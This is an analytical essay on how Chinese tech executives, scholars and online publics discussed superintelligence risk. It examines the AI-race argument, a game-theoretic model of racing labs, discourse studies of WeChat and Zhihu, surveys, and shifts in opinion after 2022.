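Li and Lee never wrote the argument about falling behind as a proof, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. AI will decide the fortunes of nations and companies.
2. Those who start late may never catch up.
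3. Caution slows development.

These claims imply that too much caution is a bigger risk than too little. Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* gave the fullest account of the rivalry. He called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race. He thought the great discoveries in AI had already been made and the contest was now about putting them to use. He believed this favoured China, which had plenty of data, hungry entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government. In self-driving machines, for example, he scored the United States ahead by 90 to 10 but expected the two countries to be level within five years.

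That was a reasonable guess about self-driving cars, since Baidu and the American company Waymo were both running driverless taxis by 2023. But ChatGPT, released in 2022, came from the kind of research Lee had thought less important than applying existing methods. The book also does not present falling behind as the greatest danger. In its chapter on superintelligence, "Utopia, Dystopia, and the Real AI Crisis", the real crisis is unemployment.

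Li had learned the second premise from experience. He admitted in 2018 that Baidu had missed the mobile internet in 2011 and 2012 and that he had been "a little scared", according to Pandaily's *Robin Li*. But companies that start late can sometimes catch up. The shopping app Pinduoduo started in 2015, after Alibaba had dominated online retail for a decade, and its parent company passed Alibaba in market value in late 2023. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's new kind of reasoning model within about four months. Nor does starting early guarantee a lead. Baidu invested in AI before most of its Chinese rivals and was the first big Chinese technology company to release a chatbot, but by early 2025 the chatbots of ByteDance and DeepSeek had far more monthly users.

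If AI began to improve itself, as I. J. Good suggested it could, a lead of a few months would matter enormously because the leader would pull further ahead every week. So the second premise is strongest in the scenario that Li said would never happen. If he was right, a short delay would do China little harm.

The third premise is partly true. Testing takes time, and Musk wanted to move effort from progress to safety. But safety work sometimes makes a product better, as OpenAI found when it used a method from safety research to train ChatGPT. Baidu itself put safety first among its principles for driverless cars, presumably because few people would ride in a car they thought was unsafe.

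Li's stronger claim, that stagnation is the greatest danger, has a serious case behind it, because if AI can save lives, people will die while it is delayed. Suppose a superintelligent AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so roughly three-quarters of one per cent of humanity would die during each year of delay. Even then, and counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. The AI scientists in the survey that Muehlhauser cited put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average. Anyone who accepts a figure like that should be willing to wait several years for a method that removes most of the risk, though someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should not wait even a year.

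The more damaging objection is that a race makes the danger worse. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a World Economic Forum podcast that if everyone is racing so fast that there are no guardrails, something could go wrong. His own company is in the race, so he has a stake in the matter but is also well informed about it.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained why in *Racing to the Precipice*. In a simplified version of their model, two laboratories are racing to build the first superintelligence. One has a head start of 20 points, and each point of safety reduces a laboratory's speed by one point. A winner with 40 points of safety has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Each laboratory values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0.

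Suppose each also thinks that a safe victory for the other side would be worth 0, as bad as a disaster. The laggard will then take any risk to win. If the leader has more than 20 points of safety, the laggard can overtake it by dropping more than 20 points below it, so the leader has to stop at 20. The chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If each side instead counts the other's safe victory as worth half its own, the leader can go up to 40 points. The laggard could then win only by dropping below 20, which would give it less than a 20 per cent chance of a safe victory. Staying behind is worth 40 per cent of a half, or 20 per cent, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If losing is worth 0.8, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

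The laboratories and their machines are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how bad the rivals think losing would be. Telling people that falling behind is the greatest danger therefore makes the race more dangerous, even if the speaker never mentions safety. The effect is exaggerated in the model, which assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety work always slows a laboratory down, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

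The best reply to the objection is that a bigger head start lets the leader be more careful, so a country that trusts itself more than its rival has a reason to move faster now and use its lead to work on safety later. But both sides can reason this way, and they cannot both be ahead. Lee's own remark to Hawking is also hard to answer here. If companies with a lot of money at stake cannot restrain themselves over their users' privacy, it is unclear why they would do so over a lead in superintelligence.

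If only one country slows down, the other may win, so restraint has to be mutual. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, made this point at a Beijing forum in November 2019. She agreed with the executives that super AI was still far away, but she thought that growing hostility between China and the United States was bound to affect how they handled the risks of technology. She recalled that the Americans and the Soviets had accepted some restraint only after crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity, and asked whether it would take an even bigger crisis this time.

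## What Chinese online discussion of AI risk contained

Two research teams have studied what people in China wrote about AI online while the executives were dismissing superintelligence. Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, found that the articles they collected were strongly positive and mostly about the economy. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, found that many people were worried, often about the future of humanity. Both findings are probably right, even though they seem to conflict, because the teams collected very different kinds of writing.

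### 140,000 articles about AI

Zeng and colleagues gathered about 140,000 articles on AI published from 2015 to 2018. Some came from WeChat public accounts and the rest from People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper. The researchers expected writers on WeChat to challenge the official view.

There were too many articles to read closely, so the team used topic modelling, in which a computer program sorts texts by their vocabulary. The program uses no prior information about AI or politics, only which words tend to appear in the same articles. If "valuation", "investor" and "start-up" often appear together, it groups them into one topic, which a researcher might then name "investment". It describes each article as a mixture of topics whose shares add up to 1. An article about a face-recognition company might be 0.6 investment, 0.3 policing and 0.1 research.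 The team tried models with between 10 and 80 topics, then grouped related topics into broader themes and added up their shares.

Each article's tone score was the number of positive words divided by the number of negative words plus one. Adding one avoided division by zero when an article had no negative words. An article with 12 positive words and 3 negative ones would score 12 ÷ 4, or 3.

Discussion of AI on WeChat was surprisingly similar to that in People's Daily Online. Companies and government agencies dominated both, and most of the discussion was about AI's economic potential, with little critical debate. The researchers found no prevalent topic on social or ethical questions in People's Daily Online.

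This is good evidence about what most articles discussed, but topic modelling can easily miss a rare subject. In a model with 80 topics, the average topic takes up 1.25 per cent of the text, equivalent to 1,750 of the 140,000 articles. Hundreds of articles about whether AI might destroy humanity could therefore have gone unnoticed, scattered among topics about films, Go and robots. The measure of tone also does not show whether writers ignored this fear or answered it, because an article cheerfully explaining that machines will never threaten anybody would probably score as positive.

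### Posts about ethics and morality

Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched WeChat and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts from November 2014 to the end of 2020. They found 1,173 posts on WeChat and kept 395 after removing duplicates, promotions and purely factual news. On Zhihu they found 1,123 threads and kept 124 questions with three answers each, 372 answers in all. They read these themselves and recorded who wrote each one, whether the writer saw AI mainly as a risk or an opportunity, and up to three reasons.

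Different kinds of people wrote on the two services. On WeChat, researchers wrote 47.1 per cent of the articles, media outlets 18.2 per cent and the technology industry 18 per cent. The general public wrote only 6.3 per cent, and government-affiliated bodies and party media 6.1 per cent. The most prolific account belonged to the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3 per cent of the posts, people in industry 16.1 per cent and academics 14 per cent. Media and government accounts were almost absent.

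Zhihu posts were more opinionated than WeChat articles. On Zhihu, 38.7 per cent of posts stressed AI's risks and 19.4 per cent its benefits, compared with 27.1 and 7.1 per cent on WeChat, where many articles were academic papers that took no position.

Writers on WeChat and Zhihu also drew on different sources. Those on WeChat cited Asimov's three laws of robotics most often, but they also often cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and European ethics guidelines. People on Zhihu seldom cited anything foreign except science fiction such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, which they mostly used to explain why AI might threaten humanity. So Bostrom's argument reached Chinese readers online mainly through professors. The general public seems to have got its idea of the danger from films, where machines tend to be malicious.

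Some posts fit neither side of the usual argument. In 2014 one Zhihu user wrote that he was not afraid of AI, because human civilisation could probably survive for 100,000 years only by moving from carbon to silicon. Zhai and Peng's idea that conscious machines would be humanity's descendants is similar. Another user gave a Marxist argument that capitalists would hold AI back because people without wages cannot buy anything. Without capitalists, the user wrote, AI might run the economy and people would work only because they wanted to.

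Both teams found their WeChat articles through Sogou, the search engine run by Wang Xiaochuan, the bluntest sceptic at Boao in 2017. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found most of their Zhihu threads through Robin Li's Baidu. There is no sign that either company hid anything, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge that they could not tell how the search engines' algorithms had affected their results. Neither team could collect posts that censors had already deleted.

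### A number that cannot be right

Mao and Shi-Kupfer sorted the concerns they found into nine categories and discussed eight of them in their text. The last column of the table below gives a reconstructed count of each concern's mentions on Zhihu.

| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu | Likely number on Zhihu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for what AI does | 18.1% | 4.1% | 7 |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% | 5 |
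| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% | 8 |
| Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% as printed, probably 49.1% | 84 |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% | 16 |
| Jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% | 20 |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% | 16 |
| Systems nobody can understand | 5.6% | 2.3% | 4 |

The Zhihu figures don't make sense as printed. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call jobs the second most frequent concern there, but none of the other shares they give is larger than 11.7 per cent. The eight shares add up to only 53.6 per cent, whereas those for WeChat add up to 90.7 per cent. The ninth category would have to hold the remaining 46.4 per cent of concerns on Zhihu, which is unlikely because they said they would concentrate on the most frequent ones.

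A better explanation is that the 9.1 per cent for humanity is missing a digit and should be 49.1 per cent. Each share must come from a whole number of concerns, and the smallest total that fits the other seven shares is 171. The next is 341. Out of 171 concerns, 15 would be 8.8 per cent and 16 would be 9.4 per cent, so 9.1 per cent is impossible, but 84 would be 49.1 per cent. Humanity would then come first and jobs second, which matches the paper's ranking, and 11 concerns would be left for the ninth category.

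*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao's (2022) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also reports that Zhihu's users emphasised "especially concerns for the future of humanity". That wording would be odd if the concern ranked fifth. The study's data, which are available on request, would settle where it ranked.

The corrected figure for fear for humanity on Zhihu is 49.1 per cent, rather than 9.1 per cent. People raised this fear about four times as often as job losses, although Kai-Fu Lee had been telling them since 2017 that job losses were the real threat. The uncorrected figure would have made it one of several moderately common worries, mentioned less often than job losses.

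The figure is, however, a poor measure of how many Zhihu users feared superintelligence. If nobody raised the same concern twice in one answer, only 84 of the 372 answers, or 23 per cent, raised concerns about humanity. That category includes the fear that AI will surpass people and threaten the human race, but also the fear that it will leave people lonely or take compassion out of nursing and teaching. Some fear of superintelligence is instead counted under human autonomy, where users often worried about a self-conscious strong AI manipulating people.

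Mao and Shi-Kupfer write that fear of AI surpassing humanity was particularly common on Zhihu before 2018. They give no counts by year. Their dates are approximate because the search engines recorded the date of a thread's top answer, not the date of the question. If the fear did fade, the executives may have talked people out of it, or the excitement over AlphaGo may have worn off.

Comparisons between WeChat and Zhihu also need some caution. The authors coded 20 items from each service together to check that they agreed, and then apparently took one service each. Some of the difference between the services could therefore come from how each author coded, though this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10 and 49 per cent.

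### How people on Zhihu reassured each other

About a third of the posts on Zhihu weighed AI's risks against its benefits without taking a side. Most of these writers believed that humanity could control how AI developed, often because they distinguished weak AI from strong or super AI. Users who knew the technology were especially likely to draw this distinction.

The reasoning seems to be that the AI people use is weak, weak AI is a tool, and people control their tools. This was a fair description of AI in 2016 or 2018, and it must have been a useful reply to anyone who thought AlphaGo was about to take over the world. But it shows only that strong AI had not arrived. To conclude that people will stay in control, a writer also has to assume that strong AI is very far away or that people will learn to control it in time. Ng and Lee reasoned from the narrowness of existing systems too, though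 they at least argued that strong AI was far away. Chinese scientists and popular articles also distinguished weak AI from strong AI, so a Zhihu user could have picked up the distinction almost anywhere.

Only 14.2 per cent of the Zhihu posts, about 53, made a recommendation. The most common, at 28.3 per cent of recommendations, was that people should improve themselves and adapt. Mao and Shi-Kupfer see echoes of Daoism in this advice, although 15 recommendations are a thin basis for generalising about Chinese culture. One user advised learning some programming and quoted the ancient strategist Sun Tzu on knowing yourself and your enemy. This is sensible advice for keeping a job, but it would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence. WeChat authors were more inclined to call on the state, and laws and standards made up 31.2 per cent of their recommendations.

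### Why the studies seem to disagree

Zeng and colleagues sampled everything about AI, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer sampled only posts that came up in a search for ethics or morality. Such posts are more likely to be negative about AI. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also excluded factual news and promotions, which probably made up much of Zeng and colleagues' sample.

Posts about ethics were a very small part of the discussion. The 1,173 that Mao and Shi-Kupfer found on WeChat would make up less than 1 per cent of the 140,000 articles, even if all of them were included in that total. Searches miss some posts, so the true share was probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall tone.

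Zhihu also matters because fear for humanity was concentrated there, and Zeng and colleagues did not include it. The two teams' findings are fairly easy to reconcile on WeChat, the only service both studied. Institutions did most of the writing in both samples, and concerns for humanity came well behind responsibility, privacy and bias, even among articles about ethics.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer's search terms may also have missed some posts expressing fear of AI, because someone who asks whether robots will kill everybody might not use the word "ethics" or "morality". Zhihu may have included a good deal of discussion about superintelligence that neither team collected.

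### What people told pollsters

In November 2017, 738 Chinese internet users answered an online questionnaire about AI, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they scored its benefits at 3.90 and its risks at 3.22. Support for rules to guide and regulate AI was higher than either, at 4.01.

The risk score is hard to interpret. Two of its four statements were about AI threatening human society or its continuity, which is close to superintelligence risk. But the other two were that AI would affect future generations and change living standards, and someone enthusiastic about AI could agree with both.

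A survey about a specific worry can give a very different impression from a count of posts. The state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm surveyed 8,000 people, and 76.3 per cent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, as Soo (2018) reported in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*. On Zhihu, privacy made up 2.9 per cent of the concerns, or about five mentions. People evidently worried about privacy without writing about it under the heading of ethics. The reverse may be true of superintelligence, which is a good topic for online argument even if few people worry about it.

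Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, give the best evidence of change over time. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences surveyed 4,000 urban internet users in July 2019, a month before Jack Ma met Elon Musk in Shanghai, and 5,000 in July 2023. Between the two surveys, optimism about AI fell and agreement with the statement "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points out of 100. Attention to the subject fell from 67.5 to 59.8, which is surprising because ChatGPT had been released eight months before the second survey.

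Yang and Zhang think the public had lost its "blind" optimism and become more rational. That assumes the earlier optimism was mistaken, and people can also become more worried for bad reasons. They report that fraud was the most followed topic in AI news in 2023, at 49.4 per cent, which hints at what people were worried about. In one well-known case that year, criminals used AI to cheat the head of a technology company in Fuzhou out of 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes.

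Few surveys have asked Chinese people directly about extinction. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of elite students drew 1,028 responses from Peking and Tsinghua universities, about half from each. The researchers recruited students on each university's private message board and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. The students ranked AI last among possible threats to humanity's existence, according to a version of the *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yet 85.31 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, and 6 per cent were against it.

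Students could rank AI last, below dangers such as nuclear war, and still take it seriously. They are also far from typical, though many of them will go on to build or regulate AI. Still, the ranking is the closest thing to a direct measure of how seriously educated young Chinese people take superintelligence risk, and it suggests they don't rank it high among their concerns.

Other surveys of young people found even more optimism about AI. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported on one under the headline "Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds". Of the respondents born after 2000, 18 per cent used generative AI almost every day, and over half of the young people surveyed were making money with it or planned to. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per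 cent of Americans. However, a person may trust a chatbot to summarise a report without having any view on whether much later AI systems could escape control.

### Discussion after ChatGPT

*What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024) compares 40,618 comments posted on Chinese social platforms before the release of ChatGPT with 73,775 posted afterwards. Using topic modelling and hand coding, the researchers found that enthusiasm, fear and attention to competition between nations all grew. They describe much of the discussion as abstract and grandiose, and doubt that it could guide policy.

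Much of the discussion was also about more practical matters. *The Absence of ChatGPT's Presence* (2024) reports that people on Weibo were enthusiastic about possible uses of large language models, worried about ethics and legality, and eager to get around the restrictions on using foreign models in China.

Zhang Bei (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 Weibo posts from August 2023 to January 2025 and reports that posts raising existential or justice concerns drew up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy. This figure probably compares types of account, not subjects, so it is weak evidence that existential fear had become popular. In Zhang's data, "gold V" accounts, which belong to popular individuals, averaged 117.95 likes a post, also 7.3 times the 16.09 for "blue V" accounts, which belong to organisations. Celebrities get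 more likes than government offices whatever they write about. The biggest campaign in the study, with 2.3 billion views, was about cheating with AI.

Chinese journalists sharply criticised what companies were already doing with AI. *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (2024) examines 23 investigations that circulated on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. One of the study's authors described some of them in Sixth Tone, including reports that dating apps trained users to click on the "right" profiles and that delivery riders risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. The journalists used the language of superintelligence risk, writing of algorithms "taking control" and "ruling" parts of life, but they meant control by the platforms' owners. They usually portrayed the state as the protector. Because the study covers only investigations, it cannot show what was typical, but it does show that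 writers could openly criticise AI companies if they left the government out of their criticism.

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* finds that Chinese scholars' short-term concerns about AI mostly matched those in international guidelines, but their long-term concerns differed in some significant ways. The scholars preferred binding regulation to voluntary guidelines.

### Who had heard the executives?

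None of this research measured whether the people who wrote posts or answered surveys had seen anything the executives said. Zeng and colleagues found that companies dominated the discussion, but a product announcement from Alibaba is very different from a speech by Jack Ma about the fate of humanity. Mao and Shi-Kupfer recorded the foreign sources that people cited, including Bostrom and Asimov, but not the Chinese ones, so their results don't show how often people cited Kai-Fu Lee.

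Respondents to the November 2017 questionnaire reported how often they used television, newspapers, Weibo and WeChat to follow AI. Those who used television and WeChat more saw more benefit in AI, and those who used newspapers more saw less. But respondents were not asked whose opinions they had come across, and people who already like AI may choose to follow it more.

*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) addresses the more relevant question of how online opinion leaders shape what Chinese university students think about AI. But it came out years after most of the executives' statements, and students' memories of 2017 would not be a reliable guide to what they read then.

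Some of the missing evidence may still be recoverable. The executives used distinctive phrases, such as Ng's overpopulation on Mars, Lee's sesame seed and watermelon, and Ma's contrast between cleverness and wisdom. A researcher could search old Zhihu answers for these phrases and the executives' names, then check whether the people who used them were also the ones who dismissed the risk.

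## Whether the executives shaped what counted as a sensible concern

A sensible concern here means one that a person can raise without others treating him as ignorant or alarmist. In China in 2017, someone who said AI might replace bank tellers was raising a sensible concern, even if nobody agreed. It is less clear whether someone who said AI might kill everybody would have been treated the same way. If not, Kai-Fu Lee, Jack Ma and the other executives may have been part of the reason.

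Public figures can influence what people find sensible by putting a subject on the agenda, by framing it, or by marking a view as unserious. Agenda-setting affects whether people think about a subject at all. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that newspapers are often bad at telling readers what to think but very good at telling them what to think about. Framing affects which aspect of a subject people notice. An executive could present AlphaGo's victories, for instance, as a story about Chinese competitiveness or about machines escaping human control. Marking a view as unserious makes people who hold it keep quiet, or apologise before they speak. Daniel Hallin's 1986 book on the Vietnam War describes how American reporters gave both sides of some disputes but ignored or mocked opinions they thought no reasonable person held.

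The executives did not put superintelligence risk on the Chinese agenda. On 25 June 2014, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, reported Stephen Hawking's remark to an American comedy programme that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. It added that nobody knew whether the few things robots still did worse than people would turn out to be the last straw. This was months before Tim Urban's essay reached WeChat, and before any of the five executives is known to have dismissed the risk.

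They could still have framed the subject or made the fear look silly. The case that they did has four premises:

1. The executives reached a great many people.
2. Their message was consistent.
3. People actually came across this message, and not just the executives' remarks on other things.
4. It changed what those people treated as reasonable.

### Reach without persuasion

Lee had a very large audience. Biographies from around 2018 credit him with more than 50 million social media followers, mostly on Weibo. De Seta (2020), in *CHINA.AI*, describes him as a celebrity whose inspirational books Chinese readers love. In December 2017 he appeared in the video for Wang Leehom's pop song "A.I. Love" as a scientist who brings a female android to life. The Wire China calls his 2018 book a best-seller, but that doesn't establish how many copies sold in China. Huanqiu summarised his New York Times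 article within two days of its print publication.

A follower count is a poor measure of how many people read a particular post. Many Weibo accounts were dormant or fake, and Kai-Fu Lee also wrote about start-ups, careers and his recovery from cancer. By de Seta's figures, more than 280 million people in China watched livestreams of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol in March 2016. That audience for an AI event was over five times the size of Kai-Fu Lee's following.

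The executives' message was less consistent than it first appears. Ng and Lee said that superintelligence was remote, while Ma said that it was impossible. Within six months, Robin Li went from asking how to keep technology under control to saying that it would never dominate people. Zhang Yaqin hardly discussed the subject.

Li also learned in 2018 that a large audience may disagree. He said that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and more willing to trade it for convenience, and social media users attacked him for it, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. But people know from experience how it feels when an app misuses their data. The communication researcher Harold Zucker argued in 1978 that the media have more influence over subjects that people cannot observe for themselves, and few things are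 harder to observe than a superintelligence. Li's failure to persuade people about privacy therefore doesn't rule out that he influenced their views on superintelligence.

There is some evidence that people came across the executives' message. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, the study of Chinese academic articles, opens with Ma's 2019 conversation with Elon Musk and presents the two men as holding contrasting attitudes, so Ma's view had become part of the debate but had not settled it.

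The same study gives some reason to doubt the fourth premise. Among 262 articles on AI ethics, most of them from 2020, 88 discussed threats to human agency, a category that includes the singularity, and only 41 discussed unemployment. If Lee had convinced scholars that jobs were the real threat, unemployment would probably have come up more often than agency. But the agency category also covers whether a person can marry an AI and whether an AI can be a moral agent. Scholars may also be harder to sway than Lee's followers.

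### William Wang and the vitamin salesman

In June 2015, two years before Lee's best-known articles, William Wang told Chinese readers that the fear of superintelligence was unserious. He was replying, in the China Computer Federation's magazine, to the WeChat version of Urban's essay. Wang asked whether "singularity theory" was science, who Ray Kurzweil was and what he wanted, and whether anyone needed to worry.

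He began with the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory, which is roughly a full explanation of some part of nature that brings together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. He found that singularity theory had no strict mathematics, proof, technology, checkable standard or repeatable experiment. He wrote that it had done nothing to advance AI in the ten years since Kurzweil's book.

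Wang then searched the papers of AAAI, the main international association for AI, and found none by Kurzweil and none about the singularity. He disputed Kurzweil's claims to have invented speech recognition and speech synthesis, and credited Bell Labs, IBM and researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Wang's own university. He noted that Kurzweil took 250 pills a day to live until the singularity and sold his own brand of supplements to people who hoped to do the same. Wang also listed eight tricks that an American article had accused Kurzweil of using to sell "junk science", including frightening customers, borrowing from films and citing a research report that did not exist.

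Wang turned to the technology only after this. Asked whether AI gave people reason to fear for their safety, he answered that there was "no need at all to worry" (完全没必要担心). He said speech recognisers made many mistakes with children, old people and anyone with a strong regional accent. Translation programs, he said, coped with Spanish but did poorly from Chinese or Arabic into English, and he printed a picture in which the English "translation" was the program's error message. He added that deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics.

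Wang wrote that many researchers had the opposite worry, that their programs were not intelligent at all. Eduard Hovy of Carnegie Mellon wanted to know what "bought" means to a computer that reads "Xiao Ming bought a car". Wang ended with another professor's joke about whether robots could exterminate humanity. Justine Cassell said not to be afraid, because the robots' batteries would run out in 20 minutes.

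Wang described the technology of 2015 accurately, and Kurzweil's date for the singularity had little evidence behind it. But an argument is not weaker because Kurzweil, who sells vitamins, supports it. Wang does not mention Nick Bostrom or Stuart Russell, whose worry about badly chosen goals did not come from Kurzweil. Urban had explained that worry at length in his second part. To show that AI researchers did care about society, Wang cited the hundred-year study of AI that Eric Horvitz had started at Stanford, but Horvitz's founding memo lists loss of control of AI systems among the topics to examine.

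The paper is a more thorough attempt to make a fear look foolish than anything the executives wrote. It shows no sign of their influence, and none of its twelve references is to any of the five. Far fewer people would have seen it than followed Lee, but they included the computer scientists whom journalists ask for comment.

### Scientists who thought it dangerous

In January 2018 the same magazine published an essay on strong AI by Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, one of China's leading researchers in machine learning. He wrote that mainstream AI research had never aimed at strong AI, by which he meant machines with minds of their own, and that existing techniques would not lead to it by themselves. Lee was saying much the same, but Zhou added that serious researchers should not touch strong AI even if it was possible, because machines with their own will and greater abilities than ours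 might threaten humanity's existence.

Zhou held the same view four years later, in a discussion among seven Chinese scientists recorded in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022). He said he saw no need for self-conscious creations that "may disobey or even take the place of human beings on this planet". Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed, and thought that an AI with the whole of human intelligence was neither possible nor necessary. The psychologist Fu Xiaolan objected that machines might need self-consciousness to live alongside people. The chair, Lin Huimin, said that only people could write programs, because programming takes creativity. Nine months before the discussion was published, GitHub had begun offering programmers an AI tool that wrote code.

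Like the executives, Zhou told the public that nobody was building strong AI. But he gave the danger as the reason for not building it, so he cannot have thought the danger imaginary. His proposal has problems, since it relies on every laboratory in the world to hold back and assumes that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. Still, Zhou was an eminent scientist who said in a professional magazine that strong AI might endanger humanity, and his reputation did not suffer.

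Other Chinese intellectuals disagreed openly. Tan described an "angel camp" and a "devil camp" on AI in a 2018 lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature, which DigiChina translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Ding's *The Bostrom of China* includes a translation of an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who took superintelligence seriously. By contrast, the Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin blamed science-fiction films for giving the public needless hope and panic about AI. Liu Feng, who studies how the internet resembles a brain, told a popular-science forum that some of the worries were 杞人忧天, an idiom for groundless fear that comes from an old story about a man of Qi who was afraid the sky would fall.

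That idiom dismisses a fear as unserious about as plainly as Chinese allows. But editors still treated the question as open. In July 2017, Zhu Yehua said in the title of the article in *Science & Technology Review* that opinion had split into two extremes. The same month, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui printed what it called a fierce debate on AI between two humanities scholars and two natural scientists. In Hallin's terms, educated Chinese readers were seeing a legitimate controversy.

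### The state's plan for a consensus

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English, calls on officials to publicise progress in the field through old and new media, so that the whole of society agrees on AI's healthy development, and to guide public opinion promptly when social, ethical or legal problems come up. It also encourages scientists to help explain AI to the public.

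Critics suspect the executives of trying to shape opinion, but the state announced that it would do so, and it had much stronger tools. Two months before the plan came out, the authorities banned Chinese websites from covering AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie live, even as text commentary, according to de Seta. The likely motive was national pride. Some fans got around the censors to watch on foreign sites, and others replayed the moves on their own boards.

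The state also partly controlled Lee's access to his audience. In February 2013 Weibo suspended his account for three days, apparently because he had criticised a state-run search engine. An executive would have had to consider the risk of suspension before telling 50 million people that AI was a threat to the nation, but not before telling them it was an opportunity.

State influence explains the cheerful, economic tone of Chinese writing about AI better than it explains any reluctance to discuss extinction. The 2017 plan includes the goal of making AI safe, reliable and controllable. A state-owned company published Bostrom's book, and posts about the end of humanity stayed up on Zhihu for years, with no sign that censors were looking for them.

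A comparison with France supports the view that a government plan can change how people discuss AI without help from a figure like Kai-Fu Lee. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis studied French newspapers and social media from 2012 to 2022. Before 2018, French posts on Twitter (now X) covered jobs, science fiction and people's unease about AI, as well as new products. After President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy that year, the posts shifted abruptly to conferences, business uses and ethics. The comparison is imperfect because France also had a prominent sceptic, Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and often publicly dismissed fears of superintelligence.

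AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in late May 2017, Lee's article appeared in late June, the State Council issued its plan in July, and Lee's firm posted his attack on talk of superintelligence shortly afterwards. These events happened within about ten weeks, so any of them could have caused a change in Chinese opinion later that year.

### Translated comfort and translated alarm

Chinese readers could also have learned from foreign sceptics to dismiss the risk. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg said that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", which set off his quarrel with Musk. Nobody seems to have counted how often Chinese outlets translated him. Some other foreign influences are easier to trace. Wang's battery joke and his remark about "bought" came from professors at an American university, and Fortune China translated Ng's interview from its American parent.

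Translators brought in warnings too. On 6 July 2017 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose books sold well in China, gave a talk in Beijing. Liu Dingyi, an engineer, asked about it in Wenhui Bao (2017). According to Liu, Harari had said that the organic human species would gradually come to an end, and that people now alive would see an inorganic species move to Mars.

Yu Hai, one of the humanities scholars in the newspaper's debate, replied that Harari was right to say machines had intelligence but no consciousness. He thought this was why they could not end humanity. Machines might learn what people like but would never understand why people love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He did not know whether anyone could ever give machines a heart, but he trusted future people not to let their own creation destroy them.

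Yu made the common mistake of thinking that only a conscious machine could be dangerous, and his last point was only a hope. But he took the engineer's question seriously and cited no executive in his answer. Famous foreigners argued both sides, so translation probably did more to prolong the argument than to settle it.

### What changed after 2022

In 2023 and 2024, Robin Li was still more worried about slow progress than about superintelligence, but discussion of the risk widened anyway. This suggests that the executives' dismissals were not what had kept it out of sensible conversation.

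According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which summarizes an October 2023 study by the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, a few leading Chinese experts expressed worry about advanced AI as early as 2016, but they were exceptions. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, though not enough for China's two main AI conferences to give it its own sessions. By 2023 it was a common topic of debate.

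Zhang Yaqin signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported his signature on 31 May, along with those of Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua. His signing was not a defection, because he had already left Baidu and had not dismissed the risk at Boao.

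His later actions show that he meant it. That autumn he helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). In October 2025 he signed a call to stop the development of superintelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. In 2026 he signed another declaration in London (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*).

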